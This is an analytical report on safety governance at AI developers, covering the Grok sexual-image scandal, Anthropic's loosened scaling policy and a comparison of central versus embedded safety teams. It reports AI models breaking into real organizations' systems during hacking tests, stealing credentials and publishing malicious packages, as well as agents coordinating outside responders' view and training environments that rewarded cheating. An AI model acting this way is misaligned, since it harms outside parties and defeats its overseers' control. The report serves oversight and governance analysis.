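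*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. It gives the clearest evidence among the AI cases that a merger weakened a safeguard. Safety staff at X struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact with their concerns. X's main defence against child sexual abuse material was to compare images with a database of known illegal ones. This suited a site where people uploaded existing pictures, but the new editor made it inadequate because a database check does not catch a picture that Grok has just made.

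xAI had very few people who could have dealt with this. Its AI safety team, which was responsible for major harms such as cyberweapons, had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals. Losing a single person would have cut it by at least a third. Three of the senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, in the same month that the editor reached X.

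Unclear ownership can't explain most of what happened, however. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. A better list of contacts would have sped up the warnings, but managers had already received some of them. xAI had also loosened its rules. It originally told staff to skip sexual material when they labelled data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed this rule, and one employee estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of requests to undress someone.

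This also makes the scandal a poor example of normalization of deviance. According to the former employees, xAI deliberately changed its norm to attract more users, rather than drifting away from it. Musk promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok, and staff often worked nights and weekends. The strategy partly succeeded commercially. Grok's average daily downloads were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December.

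X had weakened its safeguards long before it became part of xAI. After Musk bought X in 2022, the company laid off 30 percent of its global trust and safety staff and 80 percent of its safety engineers, according to figures from Australia's online safety regulator in Briefly's *Under Musk, the Grok disaster was inevitable*. Musk controlled both companies before they merged, so he could have put the editor on X without a merger. The important step was connecting two products whose safeguards did not fit together. The SpaceX takeover came after the scandal, so it could only have affected the repairs.

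Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal and that xAI fixed any bug that people exploited with adversarial requests. The number of images makes it hard to believe that rare bugs were the main problem. X announced that it would block revealing pictures of real people where the law prohibits them, but the Post found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app. xAI then began recruiting more safety staff.

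#### After the SpaceX takeover

Many staff left xAI around the time of the takeover. They included Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). Musk presented the departures as part of a planned reorganization and said some people suited the early stages of a company better than the later ones (Fortune, 2026).

Former employees gave a different account to The Verge. One said that "Safety is a dead org at xAI", quoted in aggregoctt's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. According to The Decoder, another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. These sources were anonymous, and several of those who left were starting their own companies. The sources were also exaggerating, since xAI published safety policies and was advertising safety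 jobs. But their account fits the Post's description of a tiny safety team. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a similar claim in a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer, who says xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could give its leaders a presentation on safety problems.

Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). This is a poor way to divide up work because it makes no particular person responsible for a task. In the British procedure, such a task would have no name beside it, and the staff at X who did not know whom to contact had the same problem. The attitude is still admirable, and it would help if every engineer who noticed a problem reported it.

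The public record does not identify who approved Grok's releases before or after the mergers. Musk was so closely involved in the product that he could probably decide any release himself, and nothing suggests that the mergers changed this. By the end of 2025, xAI had replaced its August policy with a Frontier AI Framework, partly to comply with a new Californian law (xAI, 2025). A further version took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026). The company later released Grok 4.7 with what Deutscher called "safety upgrades" (*SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). The written policies and possibly the product have improved since the takeover, but the company does not seem to have said how many people now work on safety.

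In November 2026 SpaceX cut 60 people who worked on the image generator Grok Imagine and left only a small group to maintain it, according to *SpaceX уволила 60 разработчиков Grok Imagine, оставив ИИ-генератор почти без команды* (2026), which cites The Information. Users can still generate pictures. The clearest remaining question is whether any of the 60 maintained the filters that block illegal images. If so, the company needs to have assigned someone else to update those filters when users find a way around them. A formal assessment would have identified this need before the cuts.

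SpaceX has strong financial reasons to control the images Grok produces. In its share offering, it warned that because of inquiries into those images it could lose access to some markets, as it already had, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). It had also set aside over $500 million for possible lawsuit losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). Virginia and Oregon then sued in November, alleging that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

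New Mexico followed with a lawsuit on 1 December, alleging that xAI and Musk released Grok without adequate safeguards despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, as Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports. The state also claims that xAI tried to make such images more likely when it updated the model, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. If the second claim is true, the mergers explain even less of the harm, because the company wanted at least some of the behaviour that caused it.

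### Comparing the three companies

All three companies have safety frameworks, which are among the 12 listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These frameworks would be the natural place to state who approves a release and what happens to that authority when the company reorganizes. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the frameworks of the five leading American developers sometimes lack "clear decision authority", which is why the table's rows on release decisions are vague.

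| | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main changes | Brain and DeepMind merged in 2023, responsible-AI and Gemini teams moved in 2024 | Responsible AI team dispersed in 2023, AI division repeatedly rebuilt from 2025 | Merged with X in 2025, taken over by SpaceX in 2026 |
| Published assessment of effects on safety tasks | None known | None known | None known |
| Release decisions before | Separate reviews at DeepMind and Google, final authority unclear | Unclear | Probably Musk |
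| Release decisions after | Review by the Responsibility and Safety Council, final authority unclear | Unclear, though Zuckerberg reported a safety delay | Probably Musk |
| Main later failure | Late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chatbot guidelines that allowed "sensual" conversations with children | Sexualized images of real people, including children |
| Evidence that the change contributed | Weak, since the merged unit had earlier reported on time | None, since reviewers approved the guidelines | Moderate for unclear contacts and unsuitable filters, but deliberate decisions mattered more |

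## Anthropic in 2026: commitments loosened and staff moved to security

Anthropic has written down who must approve its models, and outsiders cannot tell whether Google, Meta or xAI have done the same. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the firmest promise in its safety framework, to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Less than two months later, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work, before any public incident had forced it to. Withdrawing the promise looks like the loosening that investigators found at NASA and BP, but moving the engineers does not resemble BP's conduct at Texas City, where the company kept making cuts even in a year of record profit.

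### The old and new promises to pause

Under the policy in force from May 2025, Anthropic had to have specified safeguards in place once a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. The policy put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed, because Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. If the safeguards were not ready and no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model. It would also pause training of equally capable models until its security met the standard.

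The promise always had an exception. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), moved this concern about competitors from a footnote to the centre of the policy.

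| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Restrict the model's use and pause training of equally capable ones | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| What Anthropic must show | That a model is well below the threshold, or that the required safeguards work | Why it believes a model's benefits justify its risks |
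| Future safeguards | Requirements for each level, though largely undefined for the higher ones | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are not hard commitments |
| Regular reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public summaries | Public Risk Reports every three to six months |

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

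Neither situation covers what seems the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic also cannot inspect its rivals' unreleased models, so it will often lack the evidence that would require it to wait. The lack of evidence then becomes a reason to continue, as it did when *Columbia*'s managers refused to request photographs.

In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom. The old text mattered because it committed Anthropic to pausing even when the company might prefer not to.

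The additions have some value. Anthropic intends the Roadmap to coordinate safety work across departments, and it promises to grade its own progress publicly. By April it had met two goals, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. That goal measured only activity, like the completed tests that Hopkins warned about, but Anthropic has since set more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

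The Risk Reports have already disclosed bad news. In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The older, stricter policy was in force for most of that period, so its strict wording had not ensured that the filters ran everywhere.

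### Competition or safety evidence

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not finish before more powerful models were available. Second, the US government had moved slowly on AI safety and now prioritized competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the strictest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

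In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The critical reading is that a promise to pause has value only if the company keeps it when a rival moves ahead, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise before this could be tested. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more favourable, concluding that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than commitments a company will not follow in practice, but that the net effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies react.

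Competition and politics explain the revision better than safety evidence does. Anthropic did not give smaller dangers as a reason for it. Anthropic did cite the ambiguity of the thresholds, which is a point about evidence, but under the old rules ambiguity called for more caution, and Anthropic says it applied the relevant safeguards in doubtful cases. In an earlier revision, in October 2024, Anthropic did change a rule because its view of the risk had changed. It stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards because it had come to believe that such abilities did not require them, a judgment outsiders could dispute on its merits.

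With version 3.0, Anthropic was more plausibly avoiding trouble at the next capability levels, where it doubted that it could meet its own requirements alone, than at the level it was approaching. The timing does raise suspicion about the nearer level. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. But reaching that threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misalignment, and Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway.

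Anthropic says it considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. An open retreat is better for outsiders than a small change of definition because it is easier to criticize. Anthropic had made such a small change to its security standard in May 2025, the month it first applied the standard, by excluding more kinds of malicious insider. It argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the risk.

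### Break-ins that nobody noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed environment. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. One model took credentials from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

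The earliest of these incidents dated to April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own models' part in the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day from records it already had. The two affected organizations that Anthropic was first able to reach had not noticed anything.

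Anthropic's own review also missed a set of tests that contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company found them in August while assembling records for an outside investigation by METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity.

An outside contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and said neither had known about it. Anthropic has not said which company was supposed to check the connection before a test began. Both could have checked, and each may have assumed that the other had. ValuJet had a similar problem with SabreTech, whose clerk labelled the oxygen generators "empty". Anthropic's instructions to its models were also false, and nobody checked them against the actual test environments.

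Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of activity, so live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but it generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Like OpenAI, it watched some of its most dangerous tests less closely than its released products.

Casar, a member of Congress, complained in September that nothing in Anthropic's reply to him suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). He had asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. According to his letter, Anthropic did not answer. The second question matters more for a comparison with industrial accidents, because it is possible that no one at Anthropic was assigned to review the logs,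 whereas OpenAI staff saw warnings and did not pass them on.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later withdrew much of that interpretation because further experiments suggested that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation. The open connection was an organizational fault under either interpretation.

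### What 150 engineers could do

After the July discovery, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that the evaluations had resumed with stricter rules for contractors, and that most of the training had also resumed. Contractors must now verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and monitor the model as it works. Pausing evaluations leaves less testing before launch unless releases are also delayed, and Anthropic did not mention delaying any.

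The transfer of engineers, described in the same post, was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April and was not a response to the July incidents. Anthropic started the effort because it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

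Anthropic's headcount that April was probably between the 1,960 of September 2025 and the 5,300 of a year later, so the 150 transferred staff were between 3 and 8 percent of the company. Anthropic had estimated in its 2025 policy that adequate security would take 5 to 10 percent of employees. The transfer was large enough to matter, and it is good evidence that Anthropic could put safety ahead of products without first having a public disaster.

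Product engineers can do a lot of this work at short notice. They know the company's software, and much of the task was making changes in many places at once, such as removing unnecessary access to model weights, blocking outgoing network traffic by default and retiring old systems. If all 150 worked on it for three months, they put in 450 person-months, which would take a permanent team of 10 almost four years.

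The engineers moved to security cannot become experienced specialists in three months. Specialists often contribute most by thinking of a route that nobody has listed, while extra engineers mostly help to get through the list faster. Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". At least one of the July incidents happened in the month the effort began.

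A temporary transfer also doesn't provide for maintaining security after it ends. Anthropic wrote that its security had to grow with its infrastructure rather than "operate at a fixed capacity", but the infrastructure kept growing after the engineers returned to their products. The exit criteria resemble the conditions in the British procedure for reorganizations, but Anthropic has not said who took over the tasks the engineers left behind.

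That same month, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month. Teams had been producing environments faster than reviewers could check them, and some of the environments rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. By the company's own account, this was production pressure, and its first response was to stop production until the checks caught up. At OpenAI, Mark Chen answered a similar complaint about pace by reorganizing the safety staff. Anthropic's problem persisted, however. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in training too long.

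### Who can refuse a release

Anthropic's policy assigns one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to carry it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and monitors whether safety work has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report and decide whether to proceed with a release. This gives the officer more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. But the policy has no rule for when the officer and the chief executive disagree, and the chief executive is also responsible for revenue.

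The board approves changes to the policy and receives quarterly updates on suspected violations. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, advises the board on policy changes. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

Version 3.0 loosened these checks in one respect and tightened them in another. Previously, the chief executive and the officer had to inform the board and the Trust of a decision to release a model before going ahead. Now they must inform both promptly after approving a Risk Report. However, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models are riskier, both bodies must explicitly approve the report. The approval requirement is well placed because a company under commercial pressure would find that argument especially tempting.

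Under Anthropic's own rules, the board must have approved version 3.0 after consulting the Trust, so these checks did not prevent the loosening. Both bodies may have agreed with the change. There seems to be no public case of the officer, the board or the Trust refusing a release that the chief executive wanted.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators.

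Six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space, and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. SecureBio has less access and needs approval to publish.

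These terms seem to have taken some negotiation. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a source said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. When METR reported on OpenAI, it admitted that it was reluctant to discourage companies from inviting evaluators, and it may be reluctant again with Anthropic.

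The number of evaluators is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he called the access "a real step". Six people could still examine a few well-chosen questions. METR has a separate agreement, initially for eight weeks, to investigate the four break-ins. The agreement lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information, so METR could ask them who was supposed to check the internet connection.

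## Central safety offices or safety staff inside delivery teams

METR's evaluators at Anthropic work closely with the people they check but are still independent of them in important ways. A company can give its own safety staff a similar mix, although the debate is usually between only two options. One is a central safety office with its own staff, budget and reporting line, and the other is embedded safety staff who work inside research or product teams and report to those teams' managers.

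Independence has at least six parts, and a company can grant some of them without the others.

| Part | What to ask | A case where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who directs the safety staff's work? | NASA's space flight centres, where safety staff reported to the centre's director |
| Budget | Who can cut their money, posts or compute? | OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose compute executives set every quarter |
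| Access to information | Can they see results without asking the team they are checking? | The Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's incident response leaders did not know about the agents' message board |
| Power to stop work | Can they halt a test, training run or release, and who can overrule them? | Texas City, where managers never acted on the assessors' call for a second operator |
| Career protection | Who decides their pay, promotion and dismissal? | The shuttle programme, where safety engineers' careers depended on the managers they checked |
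| Route to the board | Can they reach directors without going through executives? | BP, where a report to the chief executive left out three major accidents |

A weakness in safety staff's information, authority or job security can make the other two useless. The Texas City assessors had good information but could not stop a startup. A veto is just as useless to a safety officer who never sees the test results, or whose career would end if they used it.

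### The case for embedding

One of the main arguments for embedding safety staff is that they can influence a model earlier, as Mark Chen said when OpenAI merged safety into research. Another is that specialists who stay away from training may not understand the systems they are judging. Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, an essay written just after the Superalignment team closed, points out that safety research and capabilities research often overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began as a safety technique and then made ChatGPT a successful product.

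The essay also argues that a separate safety team tends to create an "us vs. them" relationship, in which engineers discount even legitimate warnings. According to TNW, a central team can also become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. A review at the end of a project is especially easy to ignore because by then everyone else is ready to launch.

The essay cites *Challenger* and *Columbia* as cases where managers ignored safety teams. One reader objected on Hyperdimensional that this shows the danger of ignoring a safety team, not the advantage of having none. *Columbia* is also a poor example because the engineers who asked for photographs of the wing were doing technical work for the shuttle programme, while the safety officials deferred to its managers. The programme therefore had the embedded knowledge that the essay recommends, but lacked someone outside it who would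 act on that knowledge.

Embedding safety staff in delivery teams usually fails gradually. A manager with a launch date asks the safety specialist to help with an urgent product problem one week, then again the next. Testing gets cut without an explicit decision that anyone could challenge. The specialist may also come to share the team's view of what is normal, or settle disputes within the team, so that nobody outside hears of them.

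### The case for a central office

A central office can compare results from every team, and may notice that a model's moderate skill at hacking and moderate tendency to evade monitoring are more worrying together than either team thought. Its staff can also object to a release without antagonizing the person who sets their pay. Outsiders also know whom to hold responsible. According to TNW, regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could identify its Preparedness team afterwards as the owner of a decision.

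A central safety office may learn about a model too late or lack the skill to question its developers, and it often sees only what they choose to show it. Having such an office may also lead research teams to treat safety as somebody else's job. The office may also lack authority over the teams it oversees. After *Challenger*, NASA created a headquarters safety office but gave it no authority over the agency's centres.

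Even the Hyperdimensional essay accepts that "some centralized safety oversight is essential", so the practical disagreement is about which tasks and powers the central office should keep.

### BP after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. That September BP announced a Safety and Operational Risk function, whose head, Mark Bly, reported directly to the chief executive. According to EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division*, the function would place its own experts in BP's exploration projects and refineries, audit whether those operations followed common standards, and have the authority to intervene in any technical activity.

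BP had also appointed a safety chief after Texas City. A spokesman said Bly's role would be stronger because his representatives in each business unit could intervene if they thought the unit's practices fell short of BP's standards (Claims Journal, *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit*, 2010). The business units kept responsibility for operations. BP described the new function's task as providing "checks and balances independent of the business line" (PropertyCasualty360, 2011).

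BP's design combined the two structures. The specialists worked beside the people they checked, so they could learn about problems early, but they belonged to a separate function that reported to top management through its own line. On paper, the design gave them an independent reporting line, good access to information and strong authority to stop work. BP's announcements did not explain who would set the specialists' pay or what would happen if the head of a business unit disputed an intervention.

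In its sustainability report for 2019, BP wrote that its more serious process safety events had fallen by 32 percent in five years, excluding sites it had acquired in the previous 18 months. With those sites included, the number rose in 2019. Excluding them makes the yearly figures easier to compare, but bringing unfamiliar sites up to a common standard is one of the main jobs of a central function. BP had also changed its training and technology and created a central drilling function, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from Bly's organization.

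It is also unclear how much of the function survived BP's later reorganizations:

- In February 2016 safety and operational risk became one of several responsibilities of a new deputy chief executive, Lamar McKay, along with strategy, technology and ethics (BP (2016)). This seems to have moved it a step further from the chief executive.
- In 2020 BP dismantled its two main business segments and formed 11 teams. One executive ran a production team whose purpose was "driving safety, efficiency and value growth", according to Natural Gas World's *BP Restructures for Net-Zero Carbon Future*. BP also cut its senior leadership posts from 250 to 120, as Energy Voice reported.
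- In April 2024 BP had five support functions reporting at the top level, and Oil and Gas Investor's list of them does not include safety.
- In June 2026 BP announced a return to separate upstream and downstream businesses, which reversed the 2020 structure (Rigzone's *BP CEO Shakes Up Structure*).

BP may have kept the specialists and their powers under another name. Its annual report for 2025 still treats safety and operational risk as a separate category, and mentions "specialist risk and control functions" as well as internal auditors who report to the chief executive and the board (BP). Bernard Looney, the chief executive who ordered the 2020 reorganization, had earlier shown an interest in central control when he led the creation of the central drilling function after the disaster (JPT).

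Still, the function lost its own direct line to the chief executive within six years, apparently without an accident or a finding that it had failed. A chief executive who grants a safety office wide powers after a disaster can't bind later chief executives. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme has lasted much longer, and its technical authority does not depend on the goodwill of the managers it restrains.

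### Boeing's delegated certification

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX under this arrangement. They had the technical knowledge and access that embedded safety staff are supposed to have, and formal authority from the regulator. But Boeing managers directed their work and influenced their careers.

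The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Barkett and colleagues note that Boeing assessed each change as acceptable. Faulty sensor data then activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that years of successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled engineers at the agency who raised concerns about the certification. The FAA was separate from Boeing and had its own budget and legal powers, so its engineers had far more formal independence than any company's central safety office. That independence did not help enough because their managers deferred to Boeing.

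Better career protection for Boeing's certification engineers would not necessarily have prevented the crashes. If each engineer reviewed one change at a time, Boeing needed someone to assess the combined effect of the changes, as well as protection for engineers who raised objections.

Boeing later changed the reporting line for these engineers. In February 2024, an expert panel that the FAA had convened at Congress's direction reported that the change had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

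A frontier developer usually writes its own safety framework, runs most of the tests and judges the results, whereas Boeing's engineers at least applied standards that a regulator had set.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies use a model that tries to combine the advantages of both structures. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts it to AI developers:

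1. The research and product teams own the risks of what they build. Research leads handle them day to day, and preferably a single executive has final responsibility.
2. A second group gives those teams expert help but also monitors and challenges them. A chief risk officer would be accountable for it and report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.
3. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report directly to the board.

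Suppose a test suggests that a new model might help someone make a dangerous virus, but the result is ambiguous. The research team has to investigate and propose a safeguard. The risk staff ask whether the investigation was good enough and whether the team followed the company's rules. Months later, the auditors take a sample of ambiguous results, check what happened to each, and tell the board if any were forgotten.

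The third group exists mainly because outside directors are part-time and get most of their information from the executives they supervise. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that directors need an independent ally inside the company. He adds that the auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, which would give embedded staff a way to reach the board without going through their managers.

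Existing safety teams do not fit easily into the three lines of defense model. Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. This seems too strict for a frontier developer, where few other people could challenge a researcher's interpretation of a dangerous-capability test. A small risk office could borrow those specialists, provided they do not review their own work.

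This arrangement also leaves open who can stop a release. A safety function that can only monitor and challenge decisions has no veto, so a research executive can hear its objections and launch anyway. BP gave its safety function a separate power to intervene, and an AI developer would have to do the same.

Critics have found other weaknesses, mostly in finance. Risk staff can become too close to the people who earn the profits, or lack the expertise to question them. Auditors sometimes arrive too late or side with management. The extra layers can also create false confidence because, according to two scholars whom Schuett quotes, no one is really in charge when several people are.

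#### Evidence from comparisons

Comparing companies that have central safety offices with similar companies that put safety staff inside delivery teams would be a better test than accident reports. In a review of the three lines model, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, even though 75 percent of respondents in a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals said their organizations followed it.

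The closest evidence he cites concerns only internal audit. Researchers surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited with unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The design is good because units of one company share a chief executive and many policies. But the sample was small, and managers may perceive less risk after an audit even if the risk hasn't fallen. A study of the 500 largest Danish companies linked the practices of the first two groups to better financial performance, which is weak evidence about accidents.

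The argument for combining a central safety office with safety staff inside delivery teams rests on reasoning and individual cases, not measured results. The evidence may remain limited because companies combine the two in different ways and researchers cannot assign organizational structures at random.

#### Auditing a fast-moving developer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors could examine: models; the systems around them, such as monitoring and access controls; and governance, meaning who approves releases and who can override a safety decision. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest.

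Gomez and colleagues consider governance audits the cheapest and longest-lasting because governance structures change infrequently. That assumption doesn't fit Meta, which reorganized its AI division so often that an audit of who approved releases could have been obsolete within months. An audit after each major reorganization would suit such a company better than a yearly one. Yearly audits would also miss a lot at a more stable developer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so more than three would be released between audits.

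Outside auditors are more independent, but a developer may not want to show them its code. Gomez and colleagues favour a compromise in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists for particular jobs and controls what each can see.

Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have a reason to create such a function. The code requires them to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing systemic risks adequately, though they can choose how to set up that role.

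### Arrangements at four developers

The table shows where four companies stand on each of the six parts. A company marked "Unknown" may have published the answer or settled it internally, so the entry is not a finding against the company.

| Part | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | To the vice president of research and safety | Safety research under the chief executive, who also runs model development | Unknown for most safety staff | Unclear after repeated changes |
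| Budget | Unknown since Superalignment closed | Unknown | The Responsible Scaling Officer monitors resources, but it is unknown who sets them | Unknown |
| Access to information | Earlier involvement in models, promised in July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown for staff, though METR has broad access | Unknown |
| Power to stop work | Advisory group recommends, executives decide, board committee can delay | Council reviews, final authority unknown | Officer and chief executive both approve releases | One delay for safety reported, but unknown who could force one |
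| Career protection | In dispute after three dismissals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Route to the board | Through the Safety and Security Committee, which executives brief | Unknown | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of approved Risk Reports | Unknown |

Anthropic has the strongest known arrangement for stopping a release, though much depends on whether the chief executive can replace the Responsible Scaling Officer.

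News coverage focuses on reporting lines, which companies announce. Budgets and career protection are much harder to see, and both mattered at NASA. If OpenAI moved its safety teams out of research again, it could satisfy many of its critics, but the teams could still depend on research executives for compute.

### Conditions for an acceptable embedded structure

Whether safety staff should sit in a central office or a delivery team can depend on the task. People who design safeguards or monitoring tools gain a lot from working inside research. Long-term alignment research can be a separate project, as one of the Hyperdimensional readers suggested, because its purpose is to produce findings rather than police colleagues. People who judge whether the evidence is good enough for a release have the greatest need for independence from those who want to launch.

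For safety specialists inside delivery teams, the following conditions would remove most of the danger:

- The research manager directs their daily work, but a safety executive outside research decides their pay, promotion and dismissal.
- They have a guaranteed share of time and compute, which the research manager cannot reduce before a launch.
- They can see test results and incident records from other teams.
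- When they object to a release, someone outside the team's management must answer in writing. Barkett and colleagues recommend this for safety objections in general.
- A named person outside research combines the results from all teams and can delay a release. Only the chief executive can overrule that person, and must tell the board before doing so.
- The specialists can speak to a board committee or internal auditors without an executive present.

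If a specialist wants two more weeks to investigate an odd result and the research manager disagrees, in an ordinary embedded team the manager decides and the matter probably ends there. Under these conditions, the specialist can instead take the objection to the person who combines the results, and the launch waits for an answer. The chief executive can still choose to launch, but the board will know the reason.

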